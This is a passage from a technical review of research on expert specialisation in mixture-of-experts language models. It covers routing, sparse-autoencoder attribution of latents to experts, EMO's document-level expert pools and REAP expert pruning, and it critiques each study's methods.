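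To measure how mixed the experts are, Lasy and colleagues sorted the latents into about 50 clusters by meaning and took the 20 latents that best predict each expert. In one late layer of each model, these 20 fell into about 11 clusters on average. Twenty random latents would fall into 16.6 clusters on average, so an expert's latents are more related than chance but far from a single subject. Lasy and colleagues assume that if each expert had one domain, its latents would all fall into one cluster. This is too strict, because a domain like medicine could easily cover several of the 50 clusters.

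### Does the label predict what the expert does?

A label could describe an expert's inputs well without capturing any effect on the model's predictions. Herbst and colleagues tested for such an effect with direct logit attribution, which estimates how much one expert raises the score of one word. This works because each expert's output is added to the stream of vectors that the model finally turns into word scores.

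The test used ten randomly chosen experts from each of three OLMoE layers. For each expert, a language model was given only the expert's label and wrote 20 short texts, each with a trigger word on which the expert should run and a target word it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". All 64 experts in the layer were then ranked by how much each raised the target's score.

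In most cases, the labelled expert ranked first or among the top eight. Ranking in the top eight is easy, because OLMoE runs only 8 of its 64 experts per token and the rest contribute nothing, so any selected expert that raises the target's score at all will be in the top eight. The result therefore mostly shows that the router selected the labelled expert and that the expert raised the target's score. That is still well above chance, because the router selects an average expert on only one token in eight.

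As a control, Herbst and colleagues tested the same experts on texts written for other experts, and in 80 percent of cases the router did not select them. This isn't evidence of specialisation, since the router does not select an average expert on 87.5 percent of tokens. They also only traced the experts' contributions and did not remove any experts, so it is unknown whether other experts would have promoted the same words.

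An expert can look more or less specialized depending on whether one measures its inputs or its outputs. Herbst and colleagues sorted the vocabulary into clusters and measured how much an expert's mix of clusters differs from the average in its layer, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 5,000 clusters, an expert that closes brackets in LaTeX scored only 0.065 for the tokens it receives but 0.349 for the tokens it promotes, so it would look like a generalist if one counted only its inputs.

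They used the same measure to argue that late experts do narrow tasks rather than cover broad domains, because the scores were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. But splitting categories into smaller ones can only raise such a score or leave it unchanged. Their finer clusters are not exact subdivisions of the coarser ones, and they subtracted the score expected from random sampling, but we would still expect the score to rise with finer clusters even for an expert with a broad domain. The individual cases are better evidence of narrow tasks than this trend is.

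### Splitting a feature among the experts

Zhuo and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of the whole layer for each of layers 4, 30 and 46 of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each autoencoder has 1,048,576 latents, with at most 100 active on any token. The experts responsible for each active latent can be determined exactly, because two steps in the calculation are linear.

The layer's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of the eight selected experts:

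y(x) = Σₑ pₑ(x) Eₑ(x)

The sparse autoencoder calculates the value of an active latent i by multiplying this output by a fixed vector wᵢ and adding a constant bᵢ:

fᵢ(x) = wᵢ · y(x) + bᵢ

Putting the first equation into the second gives

fᵢ(x) = Σₑ pₑ(x) [wᵢ · Eₑ(x)] + bᵢ

Each term in the sum belongs to one expert. Zhuo and colleagues set negative terms to zero and divided each positive term by the total of the positive terms. The example below has three selected experts and bᵢ = −0.1.

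| Expert | Routing weight | wᵢ · Eₑ | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 22% |
| B | 0.3 | 6 | 1.8 | 78% |
| C | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 | 0% |

The latent's value is 0.5 + 1.8 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 2.0. Expert B produces most of it, although the router gives more weight to expert A.

At layer 30, the expert that contributed most to an active latent supplied 51 percent of the positive total on average, and the next two supplied 19 and 12 percent. The three largest routing weights averaged only 23, 17 and 14 percent. Zhuo and colleagues take the difference as a sign that experts contribute more to some latents than to others.

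Part of the difference would arise even if no expert contributed preferentially to particular latents. Contributions vary, so ranking them by size on each token makes them look concentrated. If a total were divided into eight parts at random, the largest would average 34 percent of it. Separately, Lo and colleagues found that routers usually select experts with longer output vectors. If the experts with the highest routing weights also produce the longest vectors, they will contribute more to every latent rather than only to particular ones. Zhuo and colleagues compared the contributions with the routing weights alone, which does not correct for differences in output length.

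### Which expert dominates a latent?

A better sign of specialisation is that the same expert repeatedly contributes most to a latent. Using 1.5 billion tokens of text, Zhuo and colleagues averaged each expert's share over the tokens on which the latent is active. They defined an expert as dominating a latent if its average share is at least 20 percent.

| Layer | No dominant expert | Exactly one | Exactly two |
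|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.0% | 57.4% | 32.5% |
| 30 | 13.6% | 62.1% | 23.0% |
| 46 | 3.7% | 56.7% | 36.0% |

Most latents thus have one or two main contributors out of 128 experts. Zhuo and colleagues note that 20 percent is far above an even share among all 128, which would be 0.8 percent. However, only eight experts run at a time. If the same eight always ran when a latent was active, an even share would be 12.5 percent. An expert that the router always ranked first would have a share of about 23 percent from its routing weight alone, enough to count as dominant even if all eight experts contributed equally to the latent before weighting. Dominance therefore depends on both what an expert computes and how consistently the router ranks it highly, much like the uncorrected scores in Zhou and colleagues' study.

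The sparse autoencoder could also create some of the pattern. It is trained to reconstruct sums of expert outputs, and each expert adds its own typical directions whenever it runs. Some latents may therefore represent "expert 50 is running" more than any feature of the text. Training a sparse autoencoder on the output of a model with random weights would show how many latents have a dominant expert before the model has learned anything.

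An expert's dominant set is the set of latents it dominates. At layer 30 the average set has about 9,000 latents, and the smallest has 224. Most pairs of experts share almost no latents, and about 40 percent of the 8,128 pairs at this layer share none. Across the three layers, 46 to 59 percent of the latents in an average expert's set are in no other expert's set.

This is largely the same finding in another form. If about 240,000 latents have two dominant experts and hardly any have more, each pair of experts shares only about 30 latents on average. How unevenly the pairs share latents is more informative. At layer 30, a tenth of the pairs account for 79 percent of the sharing.

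### Java, web pages and text formatting

To find out what the experts at layer 30 do, Zhuo and colleagues sampled up to 2,000 latents from each dominant set. GPT-5.5 explained each latent using ten passages and the words the latent promotes or suppresses. It then labeled each expert based on the most frequent words in these explanations and sorted the 128 labels into domains.

The result was eleven domains of very unequal size. Computing has 28 experts, text form 21, mathematics and reasoning 20, and applied science 18, while time and place has only four. Text form covers punctuation, document layout and garbled characters, none of which is a subject area. The number of domains means little, because the instructions asked for about ten.

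Explaining latents can also reveal functions that a count of tokens would miss. One latent is active only on the symbol "<=" in loops that perform a binary search. A list of the expert's tokens would include "<=" but would not show the connection to binary search.

Experts in the same domain mostly handle different subfields. Expert 50 handles Java, and expert 57 handles front-end web code, which runs in the browser. For each of four experts, Zhuo and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge how many of the expert's latents fit its theme, and how many latents in a sample from the other 127 experts fit that theme. The last column uses these figures to estimate roughly how much of the theme the expert holds, assuming all dominant sets are the same size.

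| Expert | Theme | Fits in the expert's own set | Fits in other experts' sets | Estimated share of the theme's latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java | 86.7% | 1.9% | 26% |
| 57 | Front-end web code | 78.6% | 3.5% | 15% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% | 24% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% | 6% |

Expert 50 is close to being a Java expert, since most of the latents it dominates concern Java. But about three quarters of the memberships for Java latents would be in the other 127 experts, because even a small rate in each adds up. This estimate is uncertain. If GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted even 1 percent of unrelated latents, expert 50's true share would be considerably higher. The estimate does show that an expert can be almost exclusive to a theme without holding most of it.

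These four were also among the clearest cases. The full list includes an expert for coding algorithms and physical fitness, one for Christian theology and role-playing games, and one for string manipulation and recipes. Lasy and colleagues' account predicts such pairs. Sorting the experts into domains hides them, because each expert is assigned to only one domain, and the expert for string manipulation and recipes is listed under computing.

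Experts that share many latents usually belong to the same domain. Of the 20 pairs with the most overlap, 19 match in domain, compared with 12.8 percent of all pairs. Experts 57 and 69, for instance, are both JavaScript experts. Some agreement in domain is inevitable, because sharing latents gives two experts similar words in their explanations. But in these 20 pairs the shared latents typically make up only about an eighth of each expert's set, so most of the words come from latents they do not share.

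These results depend on how well the latents describe the layer. The sparse autoencoder fails to reproduce 25 percent of the variation in the output at layer 30, compared with 13 percent at layer 4 and 8 percent at layer 46. Layer 30, the only layer with labelled experts, is therefore the one the latents describe worst. Zhuo and colleagues also studied only one model.

### Neurons, experts and output features

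The two studies use different units of analysis (neurons, experts and output features), and a result for one does not carry over to the others. A neuron can respond to a single concept even if its expert has no common theme. An expert's label can be good but apply only to the tokens that activate the expert most strongly. Finding that an output feature comes almost entirely from one expert does not show which of that expert's neurons produce it.

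The last gap is easy to close in principle. An expert's output is itself a sum over its neurons, so its contribution to a latent splits further:

pₑ(x) [wᵢ · Eₑ(x)] = pₑ(x) Σₙ hₑₙ(x) [wᵢ · vₑₙ]

Here hₑₙ is the activation of neuron n and vₑₙ is its output vector. This split is also exact. Expert 50 could produce its Java latents with a few dozen neurons that each serve many of them, in which case its neurons would share a function in a strong sense. It could also use a separate group of neurons for each latent, which would make it a collection of small groups with a common subject. Zhuo and colleagues studied only whole experts, so their work does not show which neurons produce the latents.

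Their method also leaves out work that many experts share. For example, a latent to which six experts contribute equally has no dominant expert, so it appears in no expert's description. They don't report how much of an expert's total output goes into the latents it dominates, so the labels, which describe what sets an expert apart, may cover only a small part of what it does.

The choice of unit can reverse the comparison with dense models. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, trained small dense and mixture-of-experts models on 10 billion tokens each and examined the entries of each layer's output vector. A language model described each entry from passages where its value was high. The score measured how much better this description fitted new passages for that entry than other entries' descriptions did. The dense model scored 0.375 and the standard mixture-of-experts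 model scored 0.268, even though the mixture-of-experts model predicted text better.

Mankash and colleagues attribute this to how experts write their output. Every selected expert adds to all entries of the same output vector, so each entry mixes the outputs of several experts, even if each expert is specialised. When they restricted each expert to a single entry of its own, the score rose to 0.523. These models are tiny, with only eight neurons per expert, and each score comes from a single trained model. Still, the result fits with Herbst and colleagues' finding of cleaner neurons, because the mixing happens after the neurons activate.

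## Does routing follow subject matter or the geometry of hidden states?

Herbst and colleagues' argument for coherent experts depends on the router sending each expert a coherent family of tokens. Researchers have disagreed since at least early 2024 about whether routers do this.

### Subjects, syntax or single tokens

Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, counted which experts Mixtral's router selected on different parts of the Pile and found no obvious pattern by subject. ArXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers used the experts in almost the same proportions. The one exception was a collection of synthetic mathematics problems, which differed slightly. Routing seemed to depend more on form, since the tokens that indent code always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share an expert.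 In the middle layer, two consecutive tokens had the same top-ranked expert 24 to 28 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent by chance.

*OpenMoE* (2024), which describes a family of open models, reports a simpler rule, in which routing depends on individual tokens. The token "ed" went to the same few experts whatever word it ended. The token "an" was also routed consistently to a few experts, whether it was a whole word or part of one. One expert received "have", "has" and "had", and another received "can", "will" and "would". The expert that received the most code and mathematics received "=" and line breaks especially often, which are common in both. DeepSeekMoE showed the same dependence on single tokens, but Mixtral did not, perhaps because its experts began as copies of one another.

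Later that year, Muennighoff and colleagues reported clear domain preferences in OLMoE. One expert in the first layer was among the eight selected for nearly every arXiv token, while tokens from ordinary web text were spread much more evenly across experts. They also found strong preferences for vocabulary. For example, an expert in layer 7 that was active on scientific papers but rarely on books seemed to specialise in units of measurement, such as "GHz". An apparent preference for a domain may therefore be a preference for certain words. In later layers, the choice of expert depended more on the token the model was about to predict than on the one it had just read.

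Lasy and colleagues measured how much of the routing the token alone explains. They used different kinds of information to predict whether the router would select each expert, and calculated an F1 score for each expert. An average expert in both models runs on 12.5 percent of tokens, so always predicting "yes" would score about 0.22.

| Information used | OLMoE, layer 11 | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 |
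|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.564 | 0.296 |
| Current and previous token | 0.633 | 0.356 |
| Largest entries of the model's internal vector | 0.666 | 0.586 |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 0.740 | 0.730 |

The current token predicts the experts well in OLMoE, but in this layer of gpt-oss-20b it is barely better than always answering "yes". The token is a better predictor in an earlier layer of the same model (0.472 in layer 4), which makes sense because attention has had less opportunity to mix in context.

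The shared-token test by Zhou and colleagues points to a similar mixture among neurons. Scoring neurons only on shared tokens raised the overlap between text groups in OLMoE from 24 to 48 percent. Common tokens therefore account for part of what domains share, but most of the difference between groups remained.

### Why similar hidden states reach the same experts

The most direct challenge to reading experts as functional units comes from Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. They start from the fact that the router sees only the hidden state, the vector x that represents the token at that layer, and multiplies it by a matrix R. The difference between the scores of two tokens is therefore

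R x₁ − R x₂ = R (x₁ − x₂)

If the hidden states are nearly equal, so are the scores, and the router will usually pick the same experts. Wang and colleagues make this more precise by considering only the few directions in which hidden states vary most. If Π projects a vector onto those directions and I leaves it unchanged, then

|R(x₁ − x₂)| ≤ |RΠ| × |Π(x₁ − x₂)| + |R(I − Π)(x₁ − x₂)|

The first factor measures how strongly the router responds to the main directions, and the second measures how far apart the tokens are along them. The last term covers all other directions and is small if the main ones contain most of the variation.

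In the middle layer of five models, tested on 16 passages of web text, pairs of tokens with similar hidden states had similar router scores. Pairs with different hidden states sometimes had similar scores too. Whole passages with similar average hidden states also used similar experts.

Routers almost inevitably treat similar hidden states alike, because any smooth function of the hidden state would. This is compatible with specialisation by subject. If a model represents medical tokens similarly, its router will tend to send them to the same experts. Wang and colleagues use their account to explain domain preferences. When they compared 100 web passages with 100 mathematical ones, pairs from different collections had less similar hidden states than pairs from the same collection. So the disagreement is about whether similarity inside the model matches the categories that people use.

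Two of their stronger claims are overstated. Their own data show that tokens with different hidden states can use the same experts, which contradicts their claim that similar hidden states are necessary, as well as sufficient, to explain similar use of experts. They also attribute specialisation to the hidden states and not to the routing architecture, even though the router's matrix determines which differences between hidden states affect routing, and they show that the balance penalty can change this.

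Suppose two tokens have the hidden states (10, 1) and (10, −1), which share a large first entry. If the router's rows are (1, 1) for expert A and (0, −1) for expert B, the first token scores 11 for A and −1 for B, and the second scores 9 and 1, so both go to A. To use the experts evenly, the router must give the shared entry the same weight in both rows. With the rows (0, 1) and (0, −1), for example, the first token goes to A and the second to B. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified penalty, showing that good balance requires any direction that all tokens share to affect every expert's score equally.

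In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balance penalty, hidden states within a passage become more alike in deeper layers, but what they share has less and less effect on routing. The router in Trinity-Mini, which was trained without the penalty, does not suppress this shared part. However, Trinity-Mini's hidden states do not become more alike with depth, and its developers used a different optimiser, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

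### Where routing departs from human categories

Wang and colleagues give three examples of routing that is hard to interpret. In the first, they took solutions written by 60 models to 30 competition mathematics questions and recorded which experts processed each solution in three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80 percent of expert use. They measured the overlap between two solutions as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Solutions to the same question written by different models overlapped by about 60 percent, no more than solutions to different questions written by the same model.

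This suggests that a writer's style affects routing about as much as the mathematical problem does. Showing that the problem has no effect would require comparing solutions to different questions by different models, which Wang and colleagues did not do. The overlap is also hard to interpret without knowing how many experts are in each set. Two random sets that each contain half of the experts would overlap by 33 percent, but sets that each contain 80 percent would overlap by 67 percent.

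In the second example, the model Ling-mini read pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as the concept to explain or the language of the answer. It used nearly the same experts to read both prompts in a pair. As it wrote the answers, its choice of experts stayed similar for some pairs and diverged for others. Prompts that differ by only a few words can lead to very different answers, which helps explain the divergence. Researchers who look only at prompts can therefore miss much of how a model uses its experts.

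In late layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated almost the same experts. When Wang and colleagues kept only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, prediction error on prompts rose by less than 10 percent. Removing the other experts did much more harm once the text included an answer. They suspect that the late layers were preparing the fixed opening of the model's answers, which is the same for every subject. Consistent with this, the effect weakened when they removed the standard chat format, and they did not see a comparable effect in an ERNIE model that does not write out its reasoning.

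If they are right, the problem lies more with subject labels than with functional grouping. Two tokens from unrelated texts may need the same processing because the model is about to write the same word after each. An expert that handles both could have a very coherent function that sorting texts by topic would not reveal. Herbst and colleagues make a similar argument when they describe experts as performing fine-grained tasks.

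### One domain or a union of unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues propose another reason why experts are hard to label simply. A layer has far fewer experts than there are narrow topics, constructions and patterns in text, so each expert must handle many of them. Under the single-domain hypothesis, an expert's features are related, like anatomy, diseases and medical procedures. Under what they call the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis, an expert handles unrelated features, so no single domain describes it.

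To test this, they needed to find the features that make the router select a given expert. They began with the expert's margin:

margin = the expert's score − the score it must beat to be selected

They then estimated how much each active latent raised the margin. A latent ranked highly for an expert if it raised the margin much more on tokens the router sent to that expert than on other tokens. They assigned each latent to at most one expert.

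The 20 best latents for each expert fell into about 11 clusters of meaning, compared with 16.6 for random latents. Lasy and colleagues take this as evidence against the single-domain hypothesis.

Two details of the method could distort these figures in opposite directions. Each latent is assigned to only one expert, so if two experts both handle medicine, one could be left with latents on less related subjects and look more mixed than it is. However, the figure of 16.6 assumes that all clusters are the same size. If some are larger, random latents would fall into fewer clusters, and the experts would be even closer to random than they appear.

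Lasy and colleagues also repeated the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b with about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. They divided each source's share of an expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. Most ratios were near or below 1, although GitHub or arXiv text was many times more common in some experts' tokens than in the full sample. If each source had its own experts, most ratios would be near zero and a few very high. The result rules out this pattern but is compatible with the enrichment that Zhou and colleagues found inside mixed experts.

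Lasy and colleagues suggest that training produces such mixtures because of the balance penalty and interference between related features. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) test both ideas in *MoE Routing Testbed*. They trained small models with one layer of 32 experts, four of them active for each token, on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts. They measured specialisation by finding the largest share of each expert's tokens that came from any one language, then averaging these shares over the experts.

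Experts specialised by language and were used evenly when the penalty required balance over many sequences of text, but when it required balance within each sequence, they could specialise only if they were used unevenly. The choice of balancing method mattered much less, and the pattern held in models 35 times larger. Some of the mixing in existing models is therefore probably due to how their developers applied the penalty, as the Qwen team's experiments also suggest.

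Falke and colleagues also built a router that gives each language its own four experts. The model predicted text best when this router handled the most language-specific half of the tokens and learned routing handled the rest. This combination did better than every model with fully learned routing. That is some evidence against the interference argument, which suggests that mixing languages within experts should help. However, languages with different scripts are unusually easy to separate because they share few tokens, so the result may not carry over to medicine and law in English.

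### How training ties a router vector to its neurons

Even if an expert's inputs are mixed, its router vector and its neurons are not independent. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, show that they learn from the same tokens. Expert e has a router vector rₑ, and each of its neurons has input weights uₑᵢ. For a token x that the router sends to the expert, the learning signals from the prediction error are

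signal for rₑ = γ x

signal for uₑᵢ = δᵢ x

The numbers γ and δᵢ depend on the error and can be positive or negative, but both signals are multiples of x. Experts that the router does not select get no such signal from the token. Over training, the router vector and the neurons' input weights become different weighted sums of the same tokens, as do the gate weights of a gated neuron. Common optimisers rescale the individual entries of these updates, so the vectors are likely to align but do not have to.

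The argument links each neuron to the router vector, but it does not imply that the neurons are similar to each other. Suppose an expert receives closing brackets, represented by (1, 0), and drug names, represented by (0, 1). Its router vector could become (1, 1), which gives both kinds of token a high score. One neuron could still learn (1, 0) and respond only to closing brackets, while another learns (0, 1) and responds only to drug names.

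In OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B, Ahrac and colleagues found that higher router scores among the selected experts were associated with larger values of gᵢ · x and uᵢ · x, measured over the whole expert. They tested this on the last tokens of 1,000 Wikipedia titles. In a model they trained themselves, the relationship was stronger for routed token-expert pairs than for other pairs, and stronger than when they matched router vectors with the wrong experts.

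The comparison between selected and unselected experts was less consistent. In OLMoE, selected experts responded more strongly in every layer. In Qwen3, this was true for the gate but not for the other input weights, while in DeepSeek-V4-Flash it was the other way round. These measures also combine all the neurons in an expert, so a few strong neurons could produce the same result as a coordinated response from hundreds.

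Ahrac and colleagues also tested whether experts use the information in the router direction. They removed that direction from the selected experts' inputs in one OLMoE layer at a time, without changing the routing. As controls, they removed 32 other directions taken from the same experts' weights. In 15 of the 16 layers, removing the router direction increased the error 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median control. But it did more damage than every control in only one layer. In most of the others, one to four controls did more damage. The router direction therefore carries useful information, but the neurons depend on other directions too.

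Ahrac and colleagues also argue that the balance penalty breaks the coupling, because it gives every router vector a learning signal from every token. They trained two models with a billion parameters, one with the penalty and one that balanced its experts by adjusting a bias for each. The average cosine similarity between router vectors was about 0.6 with the penalty and about 0.2 without it. The model with the balance penalty also had a penalty on the size of router scores, so the balance penalty may not explain the whole difference.

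Router vectors can be more similar without routing being less specialised. A component that all the vectors share adds the same amount to every expert's score, so it doesn't change which experts the router selects. Wang and colleagues expect balancing to have this kind of equal effect. OLMoE was also trained with a balance penalty, yet it is the model with the most consistent difference between selected and unselected experts, so the penalty may weaken the coupling but evidently does not eliminate it.

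The strongest evidence for the geometric account is a router with no learned weights. Ahrac and colleagues represented each expert by a running average of the tokens it had received and sent each new token to the experts with the most similar averages, with a small correction for balance. Perplexity on the training text was 15.40, which is 2.6 percent above the best learned router's 15.01. Much of routing may therefore consist of sending a token where similar tokens went before. The gap was largest on rare words and on tokens that fell between experts' averages, where a learned router apparently makes finer distinctions.

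However, overlapping inputs are weak evidence that an expert is redundant. Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, computed the 128 directions that best describe the tokens each expert receives. In six models, the directions for two experts differed about as much as one expert's directions varied between different neighbourhoods of its tokens, so the experts do not cover separate sets of directions. But the directions of the experts selected for a token still described it better than those of other experts with similar workloads. In three of the models, adding the lower-ranked selected experts improved predictions in 24 of 39 comparisons, and the rest were inconclusive.

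### Mixed experts and separate neurons

Evidence about routing can show that an expert receives unrelated kinds of token, but not how its neurons handle them. Lasy and colleagues note that an expert can represent each feature cleanly even if the router selects that expert for many unrelated reasons. In the expert that receives both spices and C instructions, the same neurons might handle both because both need some operation that a list of topics does not reveal. Or separate neurons might handle each, sharing little except a routing weight.

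Zhou and colleagues found that different text groups tend to use different neurons within the same expert, which favours the second possibility. But their text groups are broad, and they did not test the narrow combinations that Lasy and colleagues describe. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens by what they contain or by the processing they need.

To find out, a researcher could take two unrelated kinds of token that the router often sends to the same expert and make three measurements:

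| Measurement | If the expert performs one operation | If it contains unrelated specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the neurons that contribute most to each kind | High | Low |
| Effect of removing the neurons for one kind | Both kinds suffer | Mainly that kind suffers |
| Vectors that the expert adds to the output | Change the predictions in related ways | Change them in unrelated ways |

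The overlap needs two baselines, one from two samples of the same kind of token and one from random sets of neurons. The removal experiment also needs a control that removes equally active neurons from the same expert.

Low overlap alone would not prove that an expert is a mere container, because a coherent medical expert might well use different neurons for drug names and for symptoms. The researcher would also have to check whether neurons in the same expert have more closely related functions than neurons grouped by a random partition of the same layer. For this comparison, every neuron should process every token, including tokens the router would send elsewhere. Otherwise, neurons in the same expert could look related only because they process the same text.

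OLMoE would be a convenient model to start with because two groups have already analyzed it. Lasy and colleagues have used sparse autoencoders, trained on four of its layers, to identify the features that predict each expert's selection. Zhou and colleagues have scored the individual neurons in a chat version of the model.

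## Removing experts and removing neurons: EMO, REAP and RAMP-based pruning

If the neurons for an ability sit in a few experts, a model should keep that ability when all the other experts are removed. Developers have a practical reason to remove experts, because every expert takes up memory even though only a few run on each token.

### One pool of experts per document

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, changed pre-training so that small groups of experts would work by themselves. They assumed that the tokens of a document mostly share a subject. In a standard model, the router can send each token to any expert in the layer. In EMO, all tokens of a document must use experts from the same smaller pool. No one labels the documents by subject, because the router's own scores determine the pool:

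pool = the d experts with the highest (1/T) Σₜ pₑ(xₜ)

Here T is the number of tokens in the document and pₑ(xₜ) is the routing probability of expert e for token t. The method sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. The router then picks the experts with the highest probabilities for each token, as usual.

Take a document of three tokens, four experts, a pool of two, and one expert per token:

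| Token | A | B | C | D | Expert without the pool | Expert with the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tumour | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | A | A |
| the | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | D | B |
| dose | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | A | A |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.23 | | |

The document's pool is A and B, so expert D can't process "the" in it, even if D specialises in that word. B has to learn to do it instead. Because each pool needs its own neurons for common words, EMO probably spreads the functions that every subject needs over more experts than a standard model does. One shared expert, which runs on every token, may perform some of these functions.

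Wang, Bhagia and Min calculated the balance penalty over many documents, as the Qwen team had proposed, because a penalty calculated over only a few would work against the pools. They also chose a random pool size for each document, from 8 experts up to all of them.

### EMO with all its experts and with a few

EMO has 128 experts per layer, including the shared one, and runs eight selected experts per token. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained it on a trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a final phase. They also trained a standard model with the same design on the same data. With all experts in place, the two models perform about equally, although the standard model is slightly ahead on four of five sets of tests. On five tests of written answers, for example, it averages 59.7 against EMO's 57.9.

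To build a subset for a subject, they ran the model on sample questions about it, ranked the experts in each layer by average routing probability and kept only the top ones. They did this separately for 16 subject categories of MMLU, such as physics and law, with about 100 to 1,400 sample questions for each. The last column of the table shows a standard model that they trained with document pools only in the final phase.

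| Experts kept per layer | Standard | EMO | Pools only in the final phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.4 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 39.4 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 30.8 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 22.7 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

Guessing scores 25 percent on MMLU, and the full models score not far above that. With 32 experts left, EMO keeps 92 percent of its margin over guessing, while the standard model keeps 33 percent. With 16 left, EMO keeps 84 percent and the standard model does no better than guessing.

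In another pair of models, trained on only 130 billion tokens, the standard model's 32-expert subsets averaged 28.4, worse than a dense model with the same number of active parameters (33.0). EMO's subsets averaged 37.0, slightly better than a standard model trained with only 32 experts (35.9).

### Subjects instead of parts of speech

Wang, Bhagia and Min sorted the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents into 32 clusters by their routing probabilities to see what the experts respond to. An AI system then labelled the clusters. EMO's clusters include health, US politics, and reviews of films and music. The standard model's clusters include prepositions, proper names and forms of "to be". Ai2's announcement of the model, *EMO* (2026), gives the example of a health article. Almost all of its tokens fall into EMO's health cluster, while the standard model puts more of them in a cluster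 of possessives and definite articles than in any other.

The contrast is only partial, since both models have a cluster for source code and EMO also has one for the ends of sentences and paragraphs. Tokens from one document share a cluster in EMO, as expected, because the training enforced this. Different documents about health also use similar experts, which is more interesting because nothing in the training labelled them as related.

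These clusters describe the router, and Wang, Bhagia and Min did not examine individual neurons. They also did not test a subset chosen for one subject on another subject, which would have shown directly whether the subsets are specialised.

One result does suggest that they are. MMLU has a mixed category called "other", which the averages above leave out. In the EMO model trained on 130 billion tokens, keeping 32 experts cut the score on this category from 52.2 to 39.8, while the average for the 16 named subjects fell only from 38.1 to 37.0. If EMO were simply good at working with few experts, its score on the mixed category should have fallen about as little.

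### What the standard model's losses mean

Wang, Bhagia and Min conclude that standard training does not produce groups of experts that are usable on their own, and that developers have to train the model to form them. Their results support this for small subsets of experts chosen by subject, but are weaker evidence about whether neurons with a shared function are grouped together.

If a standard model had one expert for prepositions, one for closing brackets and one for units of measurement, each made up entirely of neurons with that function, its grouping by function would be perfect. Physics text would still need nearly all of these experts, so deleting most of them would ruin the model's performance on it. The standard model's routing clusters suggest something like this, so the performance it loses when experts are removed is stronger evidence against grouping by subject than against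 grouping by function.

The losses also fit what Zhou and colleagues found in current models. In Qwen3, the experts enriched for a kind of text contain most of the neurons exclusive to that text but receive only 40 percent of its routing. If only those experts were kept, most of the routing for that text would have to change.

Another part of the gap may arise because EMO processed documents with small pools of experts throughout its training, whereas the standard model had never run without most of its experts. A test version of EMO trained with a fixed pool of 32 scored 36.6 on MMLU with 32 experts and only 33.6 with all 128, so it had adapted to a particular number of experts. A useful control would be a model trained with randomly chosen pools, which would also be trained to run on few experts but without any grouping by subject.

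The model that had pools only in the final phase, about 5 percent of its training, scored 38.8 with 32-expert subsets, much closer to EMO's 41.4 than to the standard model's 30.8. Perhaps many of the neurons for a subject were already in the same few experts, and the router only had to learn to select those experts. But the final phase also trained the experts, so the neurons may have changed.

A very low score also doesn't prove that an ability is gone. On GSM8K, fine-tuning on the task raised the score of the standard model's 32-expert subset from 2.4 to 22.4 percent, compared with 29.3 percent for the fine-tuned full model. Fine-tuning helped much less on MMLU, where the subsets rose from 30.8 to 34.2 percent.

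### REAP: removing whole experts

Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, removed experts from models that their developers had trained in the usual way. REAP scores each expert by

score = average of pₑ(x) × |Eₑ(x)| over the tokens routed to the expert

REAP scores each expert by the average length of its weighted output over the tokens it processes. Herbst and colleagues also used this length when they labelled experts. Using an average instead of a total protects experts that rarely run but contribute a lot when they do. REAP then deletes the lowest-scoring quarter or half of the experts in each layer, with no further training.

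*Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) explains that after the deletion, the router still selects the same number of experts per token from those that remain. If it would have picked a deleted expert, the next-ranked one takes its place. The damage therefore depends on how much the replacement's output differs from the deleted expert's. Even an important expert can be easy to remove if another one produces nearly the same output.

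Removing half of the experts hurt Qwen3-30B-A3B much less than EMO's standard model. Lasby and colleagues scored Qwen3's experts on text that matched the task, such as programming examples for code. With half of the experts gone, its average fell from 55.8 to 54.1 percent on code and from 88.7 to 85.7 percent on mathematics. EMO's standard model fell from 13.9 to 4.9 percent on GSM8K when it lost half of its experts. A standard model can therefore sometimes do well on a domain with half of its experts. Qwen3 is a much stronger model than EMO's and the selection methods differ, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters. Lasby and colleagues also did not test Qwen3 with fewer than half of its experts, the range where EMO's standard model did worst.

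Accuracy depends heavily on which half of the experts remains. When the experts were chosen using general web text, accuracy on code collapsed, in several cases to zero. The experts that matter most for web text therefore lack something that code needs, which is evidence of a difference between domains. But choosing the experts on web text instead of code improved multiple-choice scores only slightly. With experts chosen on code, Qwen3 scored 50.3 percent on multiple-choice questions, compared with 72.1 percent before pruning.

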